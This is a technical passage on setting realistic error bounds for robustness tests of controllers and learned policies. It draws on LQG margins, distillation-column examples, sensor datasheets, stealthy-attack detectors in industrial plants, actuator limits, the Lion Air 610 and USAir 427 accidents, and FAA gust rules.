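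These guarantees say nothing about errors in individual sensors. Take an unstable plant with two states, in which x₁ grows at the rate x₁ + x₂ and x₂ grows at the rate x₂ + u. The designer penalises q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a higher q demands tighter control. The regulator is then

u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q)

If the motor delivers only a fraction m of the command, the plant is stable as long as m is greater than 2/f. Since f is always greater than 4, the motor can lose at least half its strength, as guaranteed. But if the sensor for x₁ reads low by 1/f of the true value or more, the plant becomes unstable. Tighter control means a larger f, so it makes the loop more tolerant of a weak motor but less tolerant of this sensor error.

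John Doyle used this plant in 1978 to prove that the guarantee no longer holds when an estimator replaces some of the sensors. In his version, only x₁ is measured, with noise. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear plants, estimates both states from the noisy readings and the commands. Combining this filter with the regulator, each optimal for its own task, is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

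The filter assumes that the motor delivers exactly what the controller commands. Doyle showed that the loop is unstable if the motor's strength m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). Here d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances relative to the sensor noise. Both d and f are greater than 4, so a motor 6.25 percent too strong always makes the loop unstable. The table uses these formulas with σ = q.

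| q and σ | Loss of motor strength that LQR tolerates | Low reading of x₁ that LQR tolerates | Excess motor strength that destabilises LQG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 24% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 84% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% | 0.01% |

As q and σ grow, the tolerated excess and the tolerated loss both approach zero, so no minimum margin holds for every LQG controller. Designers can avoid a fragile controller by choosing the penalties and the assumed noise differently, but they have to check the margins of each design.

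Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications*, report that this counterexample led to considerable research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins. One result was loop transfer recovery, in which the designer tunes the filter as if strong random disturbances entered the plant through the motor's channel. The filter then relies more on the sensor and less on the assumption that the motor follows its commands. This also makes its estimates more sensitive to sensor noise, so the designer gives up some tolerance of sensor errors to gain tolerance of actuator errors.

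Doyle's loop has only one sensor and one motor. A scale error of 6 percent has the same effect on stability whether it is in the sensor or the motor, because every signal passes through both on its way around the loop and the order of multiplication makes no difference. With several sensors and motors, the signals are multiplied by matrices, and the order does matter.

### A column that passes with the error in the wrong place

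*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) shows how much the location of an error can matter. The plant is a simple model of a distillation column, which splits a liquid mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy product at the bottom. The controller measures the purity of both products and adjusts the reflux, which is the liquid returned to the top of the column, and the boilup, which is the vapour rising from the bottom.

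Changing reflux and boilup by different amounts changes the quantities of the two products, which strongly affects both purities, while changing them together hardly affects the products. The column's gain is 1.972 in the most sensitive direction and 0.0139 in the least sensitive, a ratio of about 142.

Skogestad first considers a controller that inverts the model of the column. It makes large changes in the direction where the column barely reacts and small changes where it reacts strongly. With an exact model, when the target for one purity changes, that purity approaches the new target smoothly, with a time constant of 1.43 minutes, and the other does not move.

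Skogestad then let the reflux change by 20 percent more than commanded and the boilup by 20 percent less. When he raised the setpoint for the top purity by one unit and left the bottom one alone, both purities deviated from their starting values by about 6 units before settling at 1 and 0. He considers errors of 20 percent reasonable for process control, since flow measurements are never exact.

The model's gains explain the failure. To raise the top purity by one unit, the reflux must increase by 39.9 units and the boilup by 39.4. The difference of 0.5 produces the right change in the product flows. With the errors, the reflux increases by 47.9 and the boilup by 31.5, so the difference is 16.4, more than 30 times too large. Feedback eventually corrects this, but only after the purities have moved far from their targets.

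To cover all errors within the bound, Skogestad uses the structured singular value μ, scaled so that it is below 1 if and only if the loop meets its requirement for every allowed error. For the inverting controller, μ is 0.50 for performance without errors and 0.53 for stability with errors. Both values are below 1, but μ for performance with errors is 5.78.

When Skogestad applied the same relative error to the purities (the plant's outputs) instead of the flows, μ fell to 0.96, and the controller would have passed. This output error affects stability in the same way as a scale error in the purity sensors. A tester who assumed that errors of equal relative size are interchangeable could therefore approve a controller that fails with ordinary valves.

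The column also shows how pessimistic the inclusion can be for a plant with several channels. Suppose a controller without memory converts purity readings into flow changes by inverting the column's steady gains. Its L is 1/0.0139, or about 72. A reading error of 0.01 can shift the flows by 0.72, but only in the direction to which the column barely reacts, so the resulting steady change in purity is 0.01. An actuator adversary with a bound of 0.72 covers this sensor adversary, but it can also choose the most sensitive direction and change the purities by 1.42, about 142 times as much.

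A simpler controller with a separate loop for each product was far less affected by the errors in the flows, with a μ of 1.70. It also missed the requirement because it reacts very slowly in the less sensitive direction, with a time constant of 30 minutes. A controller optimised for μ came close at 1.06. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) reached similar conclusions with a more realistic model. A controller that separates the two products by inverting the column's steady gains was unacceptable when the flows had errors, but two simple loops were not sensitive to differences between the model and the plant.

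Another remedy is to change which flows the controller commands. Skogestad repeated the test with a controller that sets the flow of the top product directly, along with the boilup. An error in the boilup then no longer changes the quantities of the two products. The inverting controller met the requirement with the same 20 percent errors, although the column still reacted about 71 times as strongly in one direction as in the other.

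## How large a sensor offset may be

The size of the allowed offset can decide the result of a sensor test. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, falsified the readings of policies trained to respect safety limits. One policy drove a simulated car for 300 steps, with a cost of up to 1 for each step in which the car left its corridor or broke a speed limit. With offsets of up to 0.05 in every reading, the policy looked nearly safe, with an average cost per run of 1.9. With offsets of up to 0.20, the average rose to 257, which means the policy broke its limits in most steps.

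A tester needs a reason for choosing one bound on the offset over another. A proof can sometimes establish the smallest offset that makes a policy fail, but not whether a real sensor would ever be off by that much.

### From a datasheet to a bound

Datasheets list several kinds of error separately because they behave differently over time. The table converts them into a bound on the offset for a gyroscope on a robot that turns at up to 3 rad/s. The specification is invented.

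| Kind of error | Specification | Assumption | Largest error (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias after start-up | 0.010 rad/s | None | 0.010 |
| Drift with temperature | 0.0002 rad/s per °C | 30 °C away from the calibration temperature | 0.006 |
| Scale error | 0.5% of the turning rate | Turning at 3 rad/s | 0.015 |
| Noise | 0.0002 rad/s per √Hz | Bandwidth of 100 Hz, four standard deviations | 0.008 |
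| Rounding | Steps of 0.0003 rad/s | Half a step | 0.00015 |
| Total | | | 0.039 |

Noise is the only entry without a natural maximum. Multiplying the noise density by the square root of the bandwidth gives a standard deviation of 0.002 rad/s. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one reading in 16,000 will be off by more than four standard deviations. At 50 readings a second, that happens about every five minutes, so the bound for a longer run needs to be more than four standard deviations. Manufacturers often list typical values for the other entries, but a worst-case bound requires guaranteed maximums.

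The total also does not show how the errors change over time. The bias, temperature drift and scale error stay nearly constant during a short run, and only the noise changes from one reading to the next. An adversary with a single bound of 0.039 rad/s can change the offset by 0.078 rad/s between readings, while the noise of this gyroscope can change it by only 0.016 rad/s.

A more realistic test draws a constant bias of up to 0.016 rad/s and a scale error of up to 0.5 percent at the start of each run, then adds a new error of up to 0.008 at each step. Whether an error stays constant or changes at each step can determine whether a policy passes. In the earlier example of a cart with a gain of 15, the cart stayed within its 0.5 m limit under a constant offset but exceeded it under an offset of the same size that changed sign at every step.

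These figures are for a healthy sensor. A constant shift of 0.3 rad/s made the walking robot of Ziegler and colleagues fail. That shift is nearly eight times the total in the table, so on a gyroscope like this one it would represent a fault.

### Calibration and range

The error bound on a datasheet has to cover every unit the manufacturer sells, so a tester who has the actual device can often justify a tighter bound by calibrating it. Calibration means comparing the device's readings with a trusted reference and correcting the regular part of the error. The differences that remain are called calibration residuals.

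If the tester has n independent residuals, and conditions in use match those during calibration, the chance that the next error exceeds all of them is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 residuals, the chance is at most one in a thousand.

Testers can easily mistake repeated readings for independent samples of the start-up bias. Ten thousand readings taken after one start-up contain ten thousand samples of the noise but only one sample of that bias. To learn how much the bias varies, the tester has to restart the sensor many times at the temperatures and vibration levels expected in operation.

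At the other extreme, the sensor's range limits even an unexplained error. A working interface reports only values between a minimum and a maximum, and software can easily reject anything outside them. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) first limited their adversary only by this range. They simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa, and falsified one sensor at a time.

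Readings at either end of the range did the most harm, but only some of them were dangerous. When the pressure sensor read its minimum, the controller closed a valve to raise the pressure, and the true pressure passed the 3,000 kPa limit. When a concentration sensor read its maximum for 30 hours, the pressure never reached the limit. In another 20 runs, the controller received no new readings for 20 hours and kept using the last one, and the pressure stayed below 2,900 kPa.

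Testing a sensor over its full range can save work. If the plant stays safe even with the reading at its extremes, determining the exact bound on the sensor's offset is less urgent. This doesn't prove that the sensor is harmless, since a reading that switches between values can be worse than one that stays at either extreme.

### Faults and deliberate interference

Specifications for healthy sensors exclude faults, which can cause much larger offsets than the specifications allow. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta. One of its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had a constant error far larger than the noise of a healthy sensor. Software that relied on this sensor alone repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a miscalibration during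 an earlier repair.

A bound for faults should come from records of how that type of sensor has failed. If no records exist, the sensor's range is the safest choice. Some faults, such as missing readings, need their own model. Li and colleagues limit one group of errors in their traffic readings with an intensity of 3.5 or 4.0, but they treat the loss of a detector separately. In one experiment, they disabled six of the twelve detector channels in an hour-long recording from a real intersection.

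An attacker can make a sensor's error grow slowly. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on a room-sized water-treatment plant, where a tank should stop filling at 0.8 m and overflows at 1.1 m. In two of the three runs they illustrate, the false reading rose more slowly than the water, and when the reading reached 0.8 m it was at least 0.3 m too low.

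### How large an error a residual detector can miss

A residual detector compares each reading with a model's prediction and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, is too large. The simplest rule checks each residual on its own. A cumulative rule also remembers past residuals:

S′ = max(0, S + |r| − b)

Here r is the residual, b is an allowance for ordinary errors, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose a false reading differs from the prediction by a constant c. After n readings, S has grown to n(c − b), so the error stays hidden only if

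c ≤ b + τ/n

Cárdenas and colleagues set b from 10,000 simulated runs without attacks, each 40 hours long. For the pressure sensor, b was 4.1 kPa, slightly above the average gap between reading and prediction. They set τ to 10,000. Their detection times are consistent with a rate of about ten readings an hour, which gives the following limits.

| Time the error stays hidden | Largest constant error |
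|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,004 kPa |
| 2 hours | 504 kPa |
| 20 hours | 54 kPa |
| Indefinitely | 4.1 kPa |

The reactor normally has a margin of 300 kPa, so the errors in the first two rows would be dangerous if they lasted. But Cárdenas and colleagues found that the reactor takes at least ten hours to become unsafe. When they halved the pressure reading, the detector raised an alarm after about 0.7 hours. The controller then switched to the model's predictions, and the pressure stayed safe.

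They also tested errors designed to stay hidden. An adversary that tried to do as much damage as possible immediately achieved little, because the cumulative sum reached its threshold when the reactor had barely begun to respond. The most harmful errors started small and grew towards the end. None of the hidden attacks made the reactor unsafe at the chosen thresholds.

This result depends on the plant being slow. A drone can hit the ground within a second, so a detector that needs several readings to react may not catch an error before it causes a crash. The same detector formula can therefore justify a small bound for one plant but offer almost no protection for another.

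Lowering the threshold τ reduces the error that can go undetected but causes more false alarms. With τ at 1,000, the largest constant error that stays hidden for 20 hours falls from 54 to 9 kPa. At that threshold, the pressure detector raised 106 false alarms in 1,000 runs without attacks, or about one every 380 hours. Each one made the controller act on predictions instead of readings, but the pressure never reached 2,800 kPa.

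### When small errors add up

The formula for c assumes that the model predicts from the commands alone, as the reactor model does. Such a model can drift from the real plant, so many detectors correct it with the latest readings. A false reading then also shifts the next prediction, and each residual contains only the newly added part of the error.

Suppose a detector predicts a tank's level once a second by adding the expected inflow to the previous reading, and raises an alarm only when a single reading differs from its prediction by more than 1 cm. False readings can then fall another 1 cm behind the true level every second. After 30 seconds, the reading is 30 cm too low without having triggered an alarm.

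A cumulative rule slows this down. Over n readings, the residuals, and therefore the total error, can add up to at most τ + nb. With τ = 5 cm and b = 0.1 cm, the reading needs 250 seconds to become 30 cm wrong. But this limit grows with time, whereas the limit for a model that uses only the commands shrinks. A tester therefore has to know how the detector makes its predictions before using its threshold as a bound.

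Urbina and colleagues measured how much each rule limits the damage in their real tank by running 20 hidden attacks of about 40 minutes each. With the single-residual rule, the tank could overflow unless they set the threshold so low that false alarms became frequent. The cumulative rule prevented a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, or eight or nine a day, which operators might not accept. That estimate comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it is based on only about three false alarms.

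A more accurate model also helps the detector limit the harm from false readings. In another part of the plant, a pump doses acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 damages filters and pipes. Urbina and colleagues found that false readings that escaped detection could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the detector used either of two simpler models. With the most accurate model, it took more than five minutes, but none of the three models could prevent it indefinitely.

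*Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, by Gualandi and Papadopoulos, warns that undetectable errors can cause large deviations in the plant. A tester who relies on a detector to justify a bound on the offset should therefore simulate the detector as part of the controller, including what happens after an alarm. The adversary can then choose any error that the sensor or attacker could produce, and the simulation shows which errors the detector misses.

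### Rate limits and redundant sensors

Software can also reject a reading that changes faster than the plant can. A car braking at 8 m/s² loses 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, so a check on ten speed readings a second must allow a change of at least 0.8 m/s between readings. While the car cruises at a constant speed, a false reading can then move by 0.8 m/s at every step and be wrong by 8 m/s after one second.

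The physical cause of an error can give a much tighter rate limit. If the gyroscope in the table warms by 1 °C per minute, its temperature drift changes by only 0.0002 rad/s per minute. This limit applies only to temperature drift, so a loose connector can still produce a sudden jump.

Comparing redundant sensors limits how large an undetected error can be. Suppose a drone has two altimeters, each normally accurate to within 0.1 m, and its software raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5 m. If one altimeter fails, its error can reach 0.6 m without an alarm, because the healthy one may be off by 0.1 m in the same direction. If the policy uses the average of the two readings, its altitude estimate can be off by at most 0.35 m without an alarm.

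With a third altimeter, the software can use the middle reading. If only one altimeter is faulty, the middle reading equals one of the two healthy readings or lies between them, so its error can't exceed 0.1 m, however large the fault is. Lion Air 610 had a second, healthy angle-of-attack sensor, but the software that pushed the nose down did not compare the two.

A detector can also compare sensors that measure different things. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues use the connection between two stages of a water-treatment process to detect attacks downstream of where they occur. Urbina and colleagues looked for closely related signals in recordings from a large water facility with more than 100 controllers. Using one signal to help predict another reduced the error an attacker could hide, provided that only one of the two was false.

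None of these limits holds if all the sensors are wrong together. Three altimeters that measure air pressure will all give the drone a wrong altitude when the weather changes. Urbina and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals at zero while driving the plant to any state.

### One number for every channel

Research on learned policies often replaces these separate limits with a single number, ε. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ε limits the change to each channel of a simulated robot's normalised readings. Normalisation usually subtracts a channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the limit in physical units is ε times the standard deviation.

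The paper uses an ε of 0.075 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. A joint angle with a spread of 0.2 rad may then be off by up to 0.015 rad, and a joint speed with a spread of 3 rad/s by up to 0.225 rad/s. These limits come from how much the joint's angle and speed varied in the data used for normalisation, not from a sensor.

For a simple joint encoder, the offset limits for angle and speed can exceed the rounding error by very different factors. With 4,096 steps per turn, rounding causes an angle error of at most about 0.0008 rad, and the limit of 0.015 rad is roughly twenty times that. If the software calculates speed from successive angles 50 times a second, rounding causes a speed error of up to 0.08 rad/s, and the limit of 0.225 rad/s is only about three times that.

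Because the allowed offset depends on movement, a test can also be too easy. Suppose a drone hovers steadily, with an altitude spread of only 0.02 m. An ε of 0.075 then allows an altitude error of 1.5 mm, although a real altimeter could easily be off by 10 cm. A steadier policy receives smaller offsets, so two policies tested with the same ε may face different physical errors.

The values of ε for simulated robots range from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a robot arm. Differences in sensor quality probably don't explain this thirtyfold range. If a channel follows a normal distribution, an ε of 1.5 lets the adversary replace an average reading with any value from the middle 87 percent of the distribution. Such tests can still compare training methods on the same robot, as the paper does, but they don't show that a robot would tolerate errors in its own sensors.

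Normalised units sometimes have a concrete meaning. For policies that play video games, the paper scales pixel values from 0 to 1 and uses an ε of 1/255, which is exactly one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

Testers can also apply physical limits to normalised inputs by giving each channel its own ε, equal to its physical limit divided by its spread. With the spreads above, a joint angle limit of 0.002 rad gives an ε of 0.01, and a joint speed limit of 0.08 rad/s gives an ε of 0.027.

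### Raw units

Fan and colleagues apply their bound to the raw readings, before the policy normalises them, so the physical error does not depend on how much each channel varies. They also vary the bound by task, using 0.003 to 0.007 for a driving simulator and 0.05 to 0.20 for most of the others.

But within one task, a single limit still applies to channels with different units. A limit of 0.10 means 10 cm for a position in metres, nearly 6 degrees for an angle in radians and 0.10 m/s for a speed, and these errors are related only by their shared numerical value.

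Some channels have no physical unit. Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot whose policy received 128 numbers that a neural network had compressed from the camera image, plus the robot's forward speed and turning rate. Their attack, which could offset each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1, drove the robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs. Random errors within the same limit did so in none of five runs.

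No camera specification can justify an offset of 0.1 in the compressed numbers, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any image. The researchers assume that an attacker has compromised the perception software, and their result is relevant to that threat. To find out what a dirty lens or a faulty camera would do, a tester has to alter the image before the network compresses it.

When no physical limit is available, the tester can try a series of bounds and report where failures begin. The results also depend on how failure is measured. In one of Fan and colleagues' drone tasks, the share of steps that broke the safety limit rose from 9 to 26 percent as ε increased from 0.01 to 0.20. The share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 percent, which lowered the total violations per run at the larger bounds. A tester who counted only total violations could wrongly conclude that larger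 errors were safer.

### Why a box lets every sensor err at once

Separate limits for each channel let the adversary choose any point in a box, including the corners, where every sensor has its largest error at once. Independent errors almost never all come close to their limits together. If the errors on Walker2d's 17 channels were independent and equally likely to take any value within their limits, the chance that all 17 would be within 10 percent of the limits in the directions an adversary wants would be less than 1 in 10²².

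Heat can shift several sensors at once, and an attacker who controls the software between the sensors and the policy can change every reading. A box, which limits each sensor's offset separately, is a cautious choice for such errors because it includes every combination within those limits. However, a failure found inside the box may require a combination that the real sensors could not produce.

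For independent noise, an ellipsoid is often a better fit:

(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … ≤ c²

Each δ is the error in one channel, and each σ is the standard deviation of its noise. With 17 normally distributed errors, a c of 6.4 covers 99.9 percent of readings. One sensor may be off by 6.4 standard deviations if the others are exact, but if all 17 err equally, each may be off by only about 1.5. A box that limits each error to four standard deviations allows all 17 to reach four at once but excludes a single error of five. Neither set of allowed errors contains the other, so passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

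A model of sensor faults needs a limit on how many sensors can be wrong at once. The tester can let one sensor's reading vary over its full range while keeping the others within their normal tolerances, then repeat the test for each sensor. With 17 sensors, this takes 17 searches, and covering every pair takes another 136.

Channels that come from the same sensor need to share one error. If the software calculates a joint's speed from its angle 50 times a second, an angle error that jumps from −0.015 to +0.015 rad between readings causes a speed error of 1.5 rad/s, more than six times the limit of 0.225 rad/s in the Hopper example. The box excludes this combination, although an encoder fault within the angle limit could cause it. The box also allows a constant speed error of 0.225 rad/s with an exact angle, which can't happen, because the angle would be off by 0.225 rad after one second.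 Adding the offset to the encoder's reading and having the software calculate the speed from that reading avoids both mistakes.

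## How large an actuator error or disturbing force may be

An actuator has to move a physical part, which takes force and time, so its output can't jump instantly the way a false sensor reading can. This limits even an attacker who controls the actuator completely. Outside forces have no such built-in limit, so a tester has to derive their bounds from records of winds, roads and collisions.

### What the hardware can deliver

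The motor in the table is a small servo for robot joints. Its torque, resolution and backlash come from the manufacturer's manual, ROBOTIS's *XM430-W350*, and its speed comes from the product page, *DYNAMIXEL XM430-W350-T*.

| Property | Specification at 12 V | Consequence for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Largest torque (saturation) | 4.1 N·m when stalled | No command produces more |
| Largest speed | 46 turns per minute without load | The joint turns at most 276° per second |
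| Resolution | 4,096 positions per turn | The servo works in steps of 0.088° |
| Backlash (free play in the gears) | 0.25° | A dead zone of up to 0.25° when the joint reverses |

If a policy sends this servo a new position 50 times a second, the joint can turn at most 276/50 = 5.5° between commands. An adversary that switches the command between −30° and +30° at every step asks for a 60° turn in 0.02 seconds, about eleven times what the servo can do. The real joint would shake by less than 3° to either side. A simulator that moves the joint instantly could therefore produce a failure that cannot happen on the hardware.

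The tester can prevent this by adding the actuator's true position p to the state:

p′ = p + clip(c − p, −RΔt, RΔt)

Here c is the command after any perturbation, R is the actuator's maximum speed and Δt is the time between steps. The function clip limits the movement to the farthest the actuator can travel in one step.

Actuators also lag behind commands that stay within their speed limit. Bandwidth, a measure of this lag, is the frequency at which an actuator's response to a sine-wave command falls to about 70 percent of the commanded amplitude. A simple actuator with a time constant of 0.05 seconds has a bandwidth of about 3 Hz. If its command switches between two values every 0.02 seconds, it moves by only about 20 percent of the commanded amount.

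The limits depend on operating conditions. When the battery voltage drops to 11.1 V, the servo's stall torque falls 7 percent, from 4.1 N·m to 3.8 N·m. ROBOTIS also estimates that the motor can sustain only 20 percent of its stall torque continuously, or 0.82 N·m. A test that lets the motor hold 4.1 N·m for an hour is therefore unrealistic, whether the policy or the adversary commands that torque.

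Aircraft control surfaces have the same kinds of limit. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Boeing 737-300's rudder can turn up to 26° to either side at up to 66° per second when there are no air loads, so a full sweep takes at least 0.8 seconds. In flight, the rudder can turn only until the air load balances the hydraulic force. This angle, called the blowdown limit, shrinks as airspeed increases. The Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary *Boeing Model 737-3B7* gives a limit of about 15° for one 737 flying at 190 knots. A tester who used 26° for that flight would overstate how far the rudder could turn.

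### Healthy, weakened and stuck actuators

A small error bound is enough for a healthy actuator once it has reached its commanded position. For the servo, half the resolution plus the full backlash gives about 0.3°. The error can be much larger while the joint is still turning. If the command changes by 60°, the joint is still at least 54° from its target after one time step. Raising the bound to 54° would let the adversary keep the joint that far off indefinitely, so the tester should simulate the lag and let the adversary choose only the 0.3° error.

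An actuator's design often shows how large a partial loss of effectiveness can be. Two hydraulic systems power the 737's rudder, each supplying about 3,000 pounds of force, so losing one halves the force. The valve that directs the fluid has two sliding parts, and if only one works, the rudder turns at up to 33° per second instead of 66°.

These faults lower a limit on the actuator. With half the force available, the rudder can still follow a 5° command exactly if the air load is small enough, whereas multiplying every command by 0.5 would turn the rudder only 2.5°. That simpler model suits other faults, such as a damaged surface that produces half its normal effect at every angle.

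An actuator that no longer responds to commands needs separate bounds for each way it can fail. The FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024) lists such failures for airliners. This guidance accompanied *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule change that standardised how manufacturers assess aircraft systems.

| Failure | What the control surface does | What sets the size |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | Stays in one position | The positions the surface normally reaches |
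| Loss of control | Ignores commands | Often the centre, or the position where the surface floats in the airflow |
| Oscillation | Swings back and forth | The control loop, monitors and limiters |
| Restriction | Reaches only part of its range | The remaining range |
| Runaway | Moves without a command | Up to full deflection, unless a monitor or limiter stops it |

For a physical jam, the FAA bounds the control surface's position by how often flights reach it. The agency's review of airline experience found roughly one jam in every 1 to 10 million flight hours. It asks manufacturers to consider every position they expect the surface to reach in 1,000 random flights. If jams happen once in a million hours and only one flight in 1,000 reaches a more extreme position, a jam at such a position would happen at most about once in a billion hours, which is the FAA's threshold for an extremely improbable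 event.

Manufacturers without enough flight data can derive the jam positions from standard manoeuvres. In flight, for example, the roll controls are assumed to jam in the position that would sustain a roll of 12° per second, capped at half of the pilot's full input. For take-off, the FAA assumes a crosswind of 15 knots, although about one take-off in 1,000 encounters one of 25 knots. It accepts the lower figure because a jam would matter only in the short time between the decision speed and lift-off.

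The same reduction does not apply to a runaway. The FAA requires manufacturers to consider each single failure of this kind, even one they have shown to be extremely improbable. Tests of a policy that has to survive a runaway should therefore drive the actuator over its full range at full speed for as long as a monitor takes to disconnect it.

Designers can also lower the bound by limiting an automatic system's authority. The 737-300's yaw damper, which counters unwanted turning, can move the rudder by only 3° to either side. If its electronics fail but this limit still works, the error stays within 3°, even though the rudder can turn 26°.

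### A rudder that turned the wrong way

The crash of USAir Flight 427 shows that a model that allows only small actuator errors cannot cover every fault. On 8 September 1994, the Boeing 737 was approaching Pittsburgh when it flew through another aircraft's wake and rolled left. According to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU*, the rudder then moved to its blowdown limit, most likely in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The aircraft hit the ground 28 seconds after entering the wake, killing all 132 people on board.

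The NTSB concluded that one sliding part of the rudder's valve had jammed and the other had moved too far, which sent hydraulic fluid the wrong way. Pressing the right pedal then turned the rudder left. A pilot would naturally keep pressing the right pedal as the aircraft kept rolling left, and doing so held the rudder in the wrong position.

If the pilots commanded 15° to the right and the rudder went 15° to the left, the error was 30°, the rudder's full range at that speed. An additive test with a 3° error would cover a yaw damper fault but not an error this large. In the blending model, only α = 1 could reproduce the reversal, and the policy would then have no control of the rudder.

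Boeing disputed the NTSB's explanation. It could produce a reversal in the laboratory only at temperature differences it considered impossible in flight. The FAA said it could neither rule out the proposed failures nor find conclusive evidence for them. But all parties agreed that the rudder had moved to its left limit, which is enough to justify a test at full deflection, whatever the cause.

The crossover speed, as investigators called it, is the speed at which the ailerons and spoilers can just balance a fully deflected rudder. Flight 427 was almost exactly at this speed when the rudder moved, and a small loss of speed let the rudder overpower the roll controls. A few more knots would have given those controls enough authority, which might have saved the aircraft. A test of this fault therefore has to cover a range of speeds, because whether a given rudder angle is survivable can depend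 on speed.

The original certification was based on the assumptions that pilots could control a fully deflected rudder anywhere in the normal flight envelope and that a reversal was impossible. Boeing later redesigned the system with two independent rudder actuators and valves that could not reverse. It also added a pressure limiter that reduces the rudder's travel except during take-off and landing, reducing the largest possible error for most of the flight.

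The NTSB also recommended that aircraft be able to land safely after a control jams at any possible deflection. The FAA's 2024 guidance still covers physical jams only at normally encountered positions. But it treats a jammed valve that drives a surface to full deflection as a runaway, so the smaller bound would not apply to a fault like the one the NTSB proposed.

### Gusts set by rule

Aviation has some of the most detailed bounds on outside forces. The US rule 14 CFR 25.341, *Gust and turbulence loads* (eCFR), specifies the gusts and turbulence that an airliner's structure must withstand. A revision that took effect in February 2015 aligned the rule with European standards (AIN, 2014).

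The rule describes a single gust that blows up, down or sideways across the flight path. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Gust and turbulence loads* (2014) gives its shape, and FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014) explains how to calculate its peak:

U = (U_ds / 2) × (1 − cos(πs/H)), for s from 0 to 2H

U_ds = U_ref × F_g × (H/350)^(1/6)

Here s is the distance the aircraft has flown into the gust, and H is the distance over which the gust builds to its peak U_ds. The manufacturer tries values of H from 30 to 350 feet to find the one that loads each part most. Historically, the FAA has found 10 to 20 values to be enough.

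The reference speed U_ref is 56 ft/s (17 m/s) at sea level, falling to 44 ft/s at 15,000 feet and 20.86 ft/s at 60,000 feet. These are equivalent airspeeds, which correct for thinner air at altitude. They apply up to the design cruising speed and are halved at the higher design dive speed.

The table shows the gusts at sea level for an aircraft flying at 130 m/s, with F_g set to 1 for simplicity.

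| Distance to peak, H | Peak gust | Time to peak | Average rate of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ft (9 m) | 11 m/s | 0.07 s | 161 m/s² |
| 100 ft (30 m) | 14 m/s | 0.23 s | 59 m/s² |
| 350 ft (107 m) | 17 m/s | 0.82 s | 21 m/s² |

The rule therefore ties the size of a gust to how quickly it builds up. A test that only caps the wind at 17 m/s would let an adversary raise the wind to that speed in a single step, or reverse it at every step, neither of which is possible with the rule's gusts.

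The reference speeds represent gusts that an aircraft meets about once in 70,000 flight hours, or roughly every 23 years for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year. U_ref is calculated as if the aircraft spent all its time at one altitude. The factor F_g corrects for this by lowering the gust speed at low altitude, where an airliner spends only part of each flight. F_g rises to 1 at the aircraft's maximum altitude.

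A single gust may miss vibrations that build up over time, so the rule also requires an analysis of continuous turbulence. It treats the wind as random, with a normal distribution and a fixed spectrum that specifies how much of the variation occurs at each wavelength. For a linear model, the limit load is

steady load ± U_σ × A

A is the typical size of the load's variation per unit of turbulence, and U_σ sets the severity of the turbulence. At sea level, the reference value for U_σ is 90 feet per second (27 m/s). This value includes a multiplier for rare peaks, so it is not the typical wind speed.

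This formula fails when a controller saturates, because doubling the wind no longer doubles the response. The FAA notes that flight control systems are often the main source of such nonlinearity, for example because control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. For aircraft with significant nonlinearities, the rule sets the root-mean-square turbulence speed at 40 percent of U_σ, which is up to 11 m/s at sea level. The FAA also recommends checking slightly more severe conditions than the rule requires, to make sure the aircraft's behaviour doesn't change suddenly just beyond the limit. The same check is worth making on a learned policy, because its response may be very different just outside the tested range.

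Combining two perturbations at their individual limits can make a test much too severe. For engine mounts, the rule combines a vertical and a sideways gust. The FAA scales the pair down so that it is as rare as a single gust, which gives a combined load of

0.85 × √(vertical load² + sideways load²)

If each gust alone causes a load of 1, the pair causes 1.2, whereas adding the two limits would give 2. The FAA applies similar reasoning to jammed controls. If an automatic system moves a control surface to counter a gust, the FAA calculates the jam position using a gust of only 15 feet per second (4.6 m/s), because jams are rare.

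These rules cover structural loads on large aircraft, so a policy tester can reuse their method more safely than their numbers. Even the shortest gust in the rules takes 9 metres to reach its peak, a distance a small drone flying at 10 m/s would cover in 0.9 seconds. Near buildings, the wind can change over much shorter distances.

### Cars and ground robots

Car standards cover parts of the same problem. ISO 8608 classifies road surfaces by the spectrum of their bumps, much as the turbulence rule describes moving air. ISO 12021 describes how to measure a car's response to an artificial side wind. Neither specifies the worst disturbance that a control policy must survive, so the tester has to choose a road class or wind speed and justify the choice by where the car will drive.

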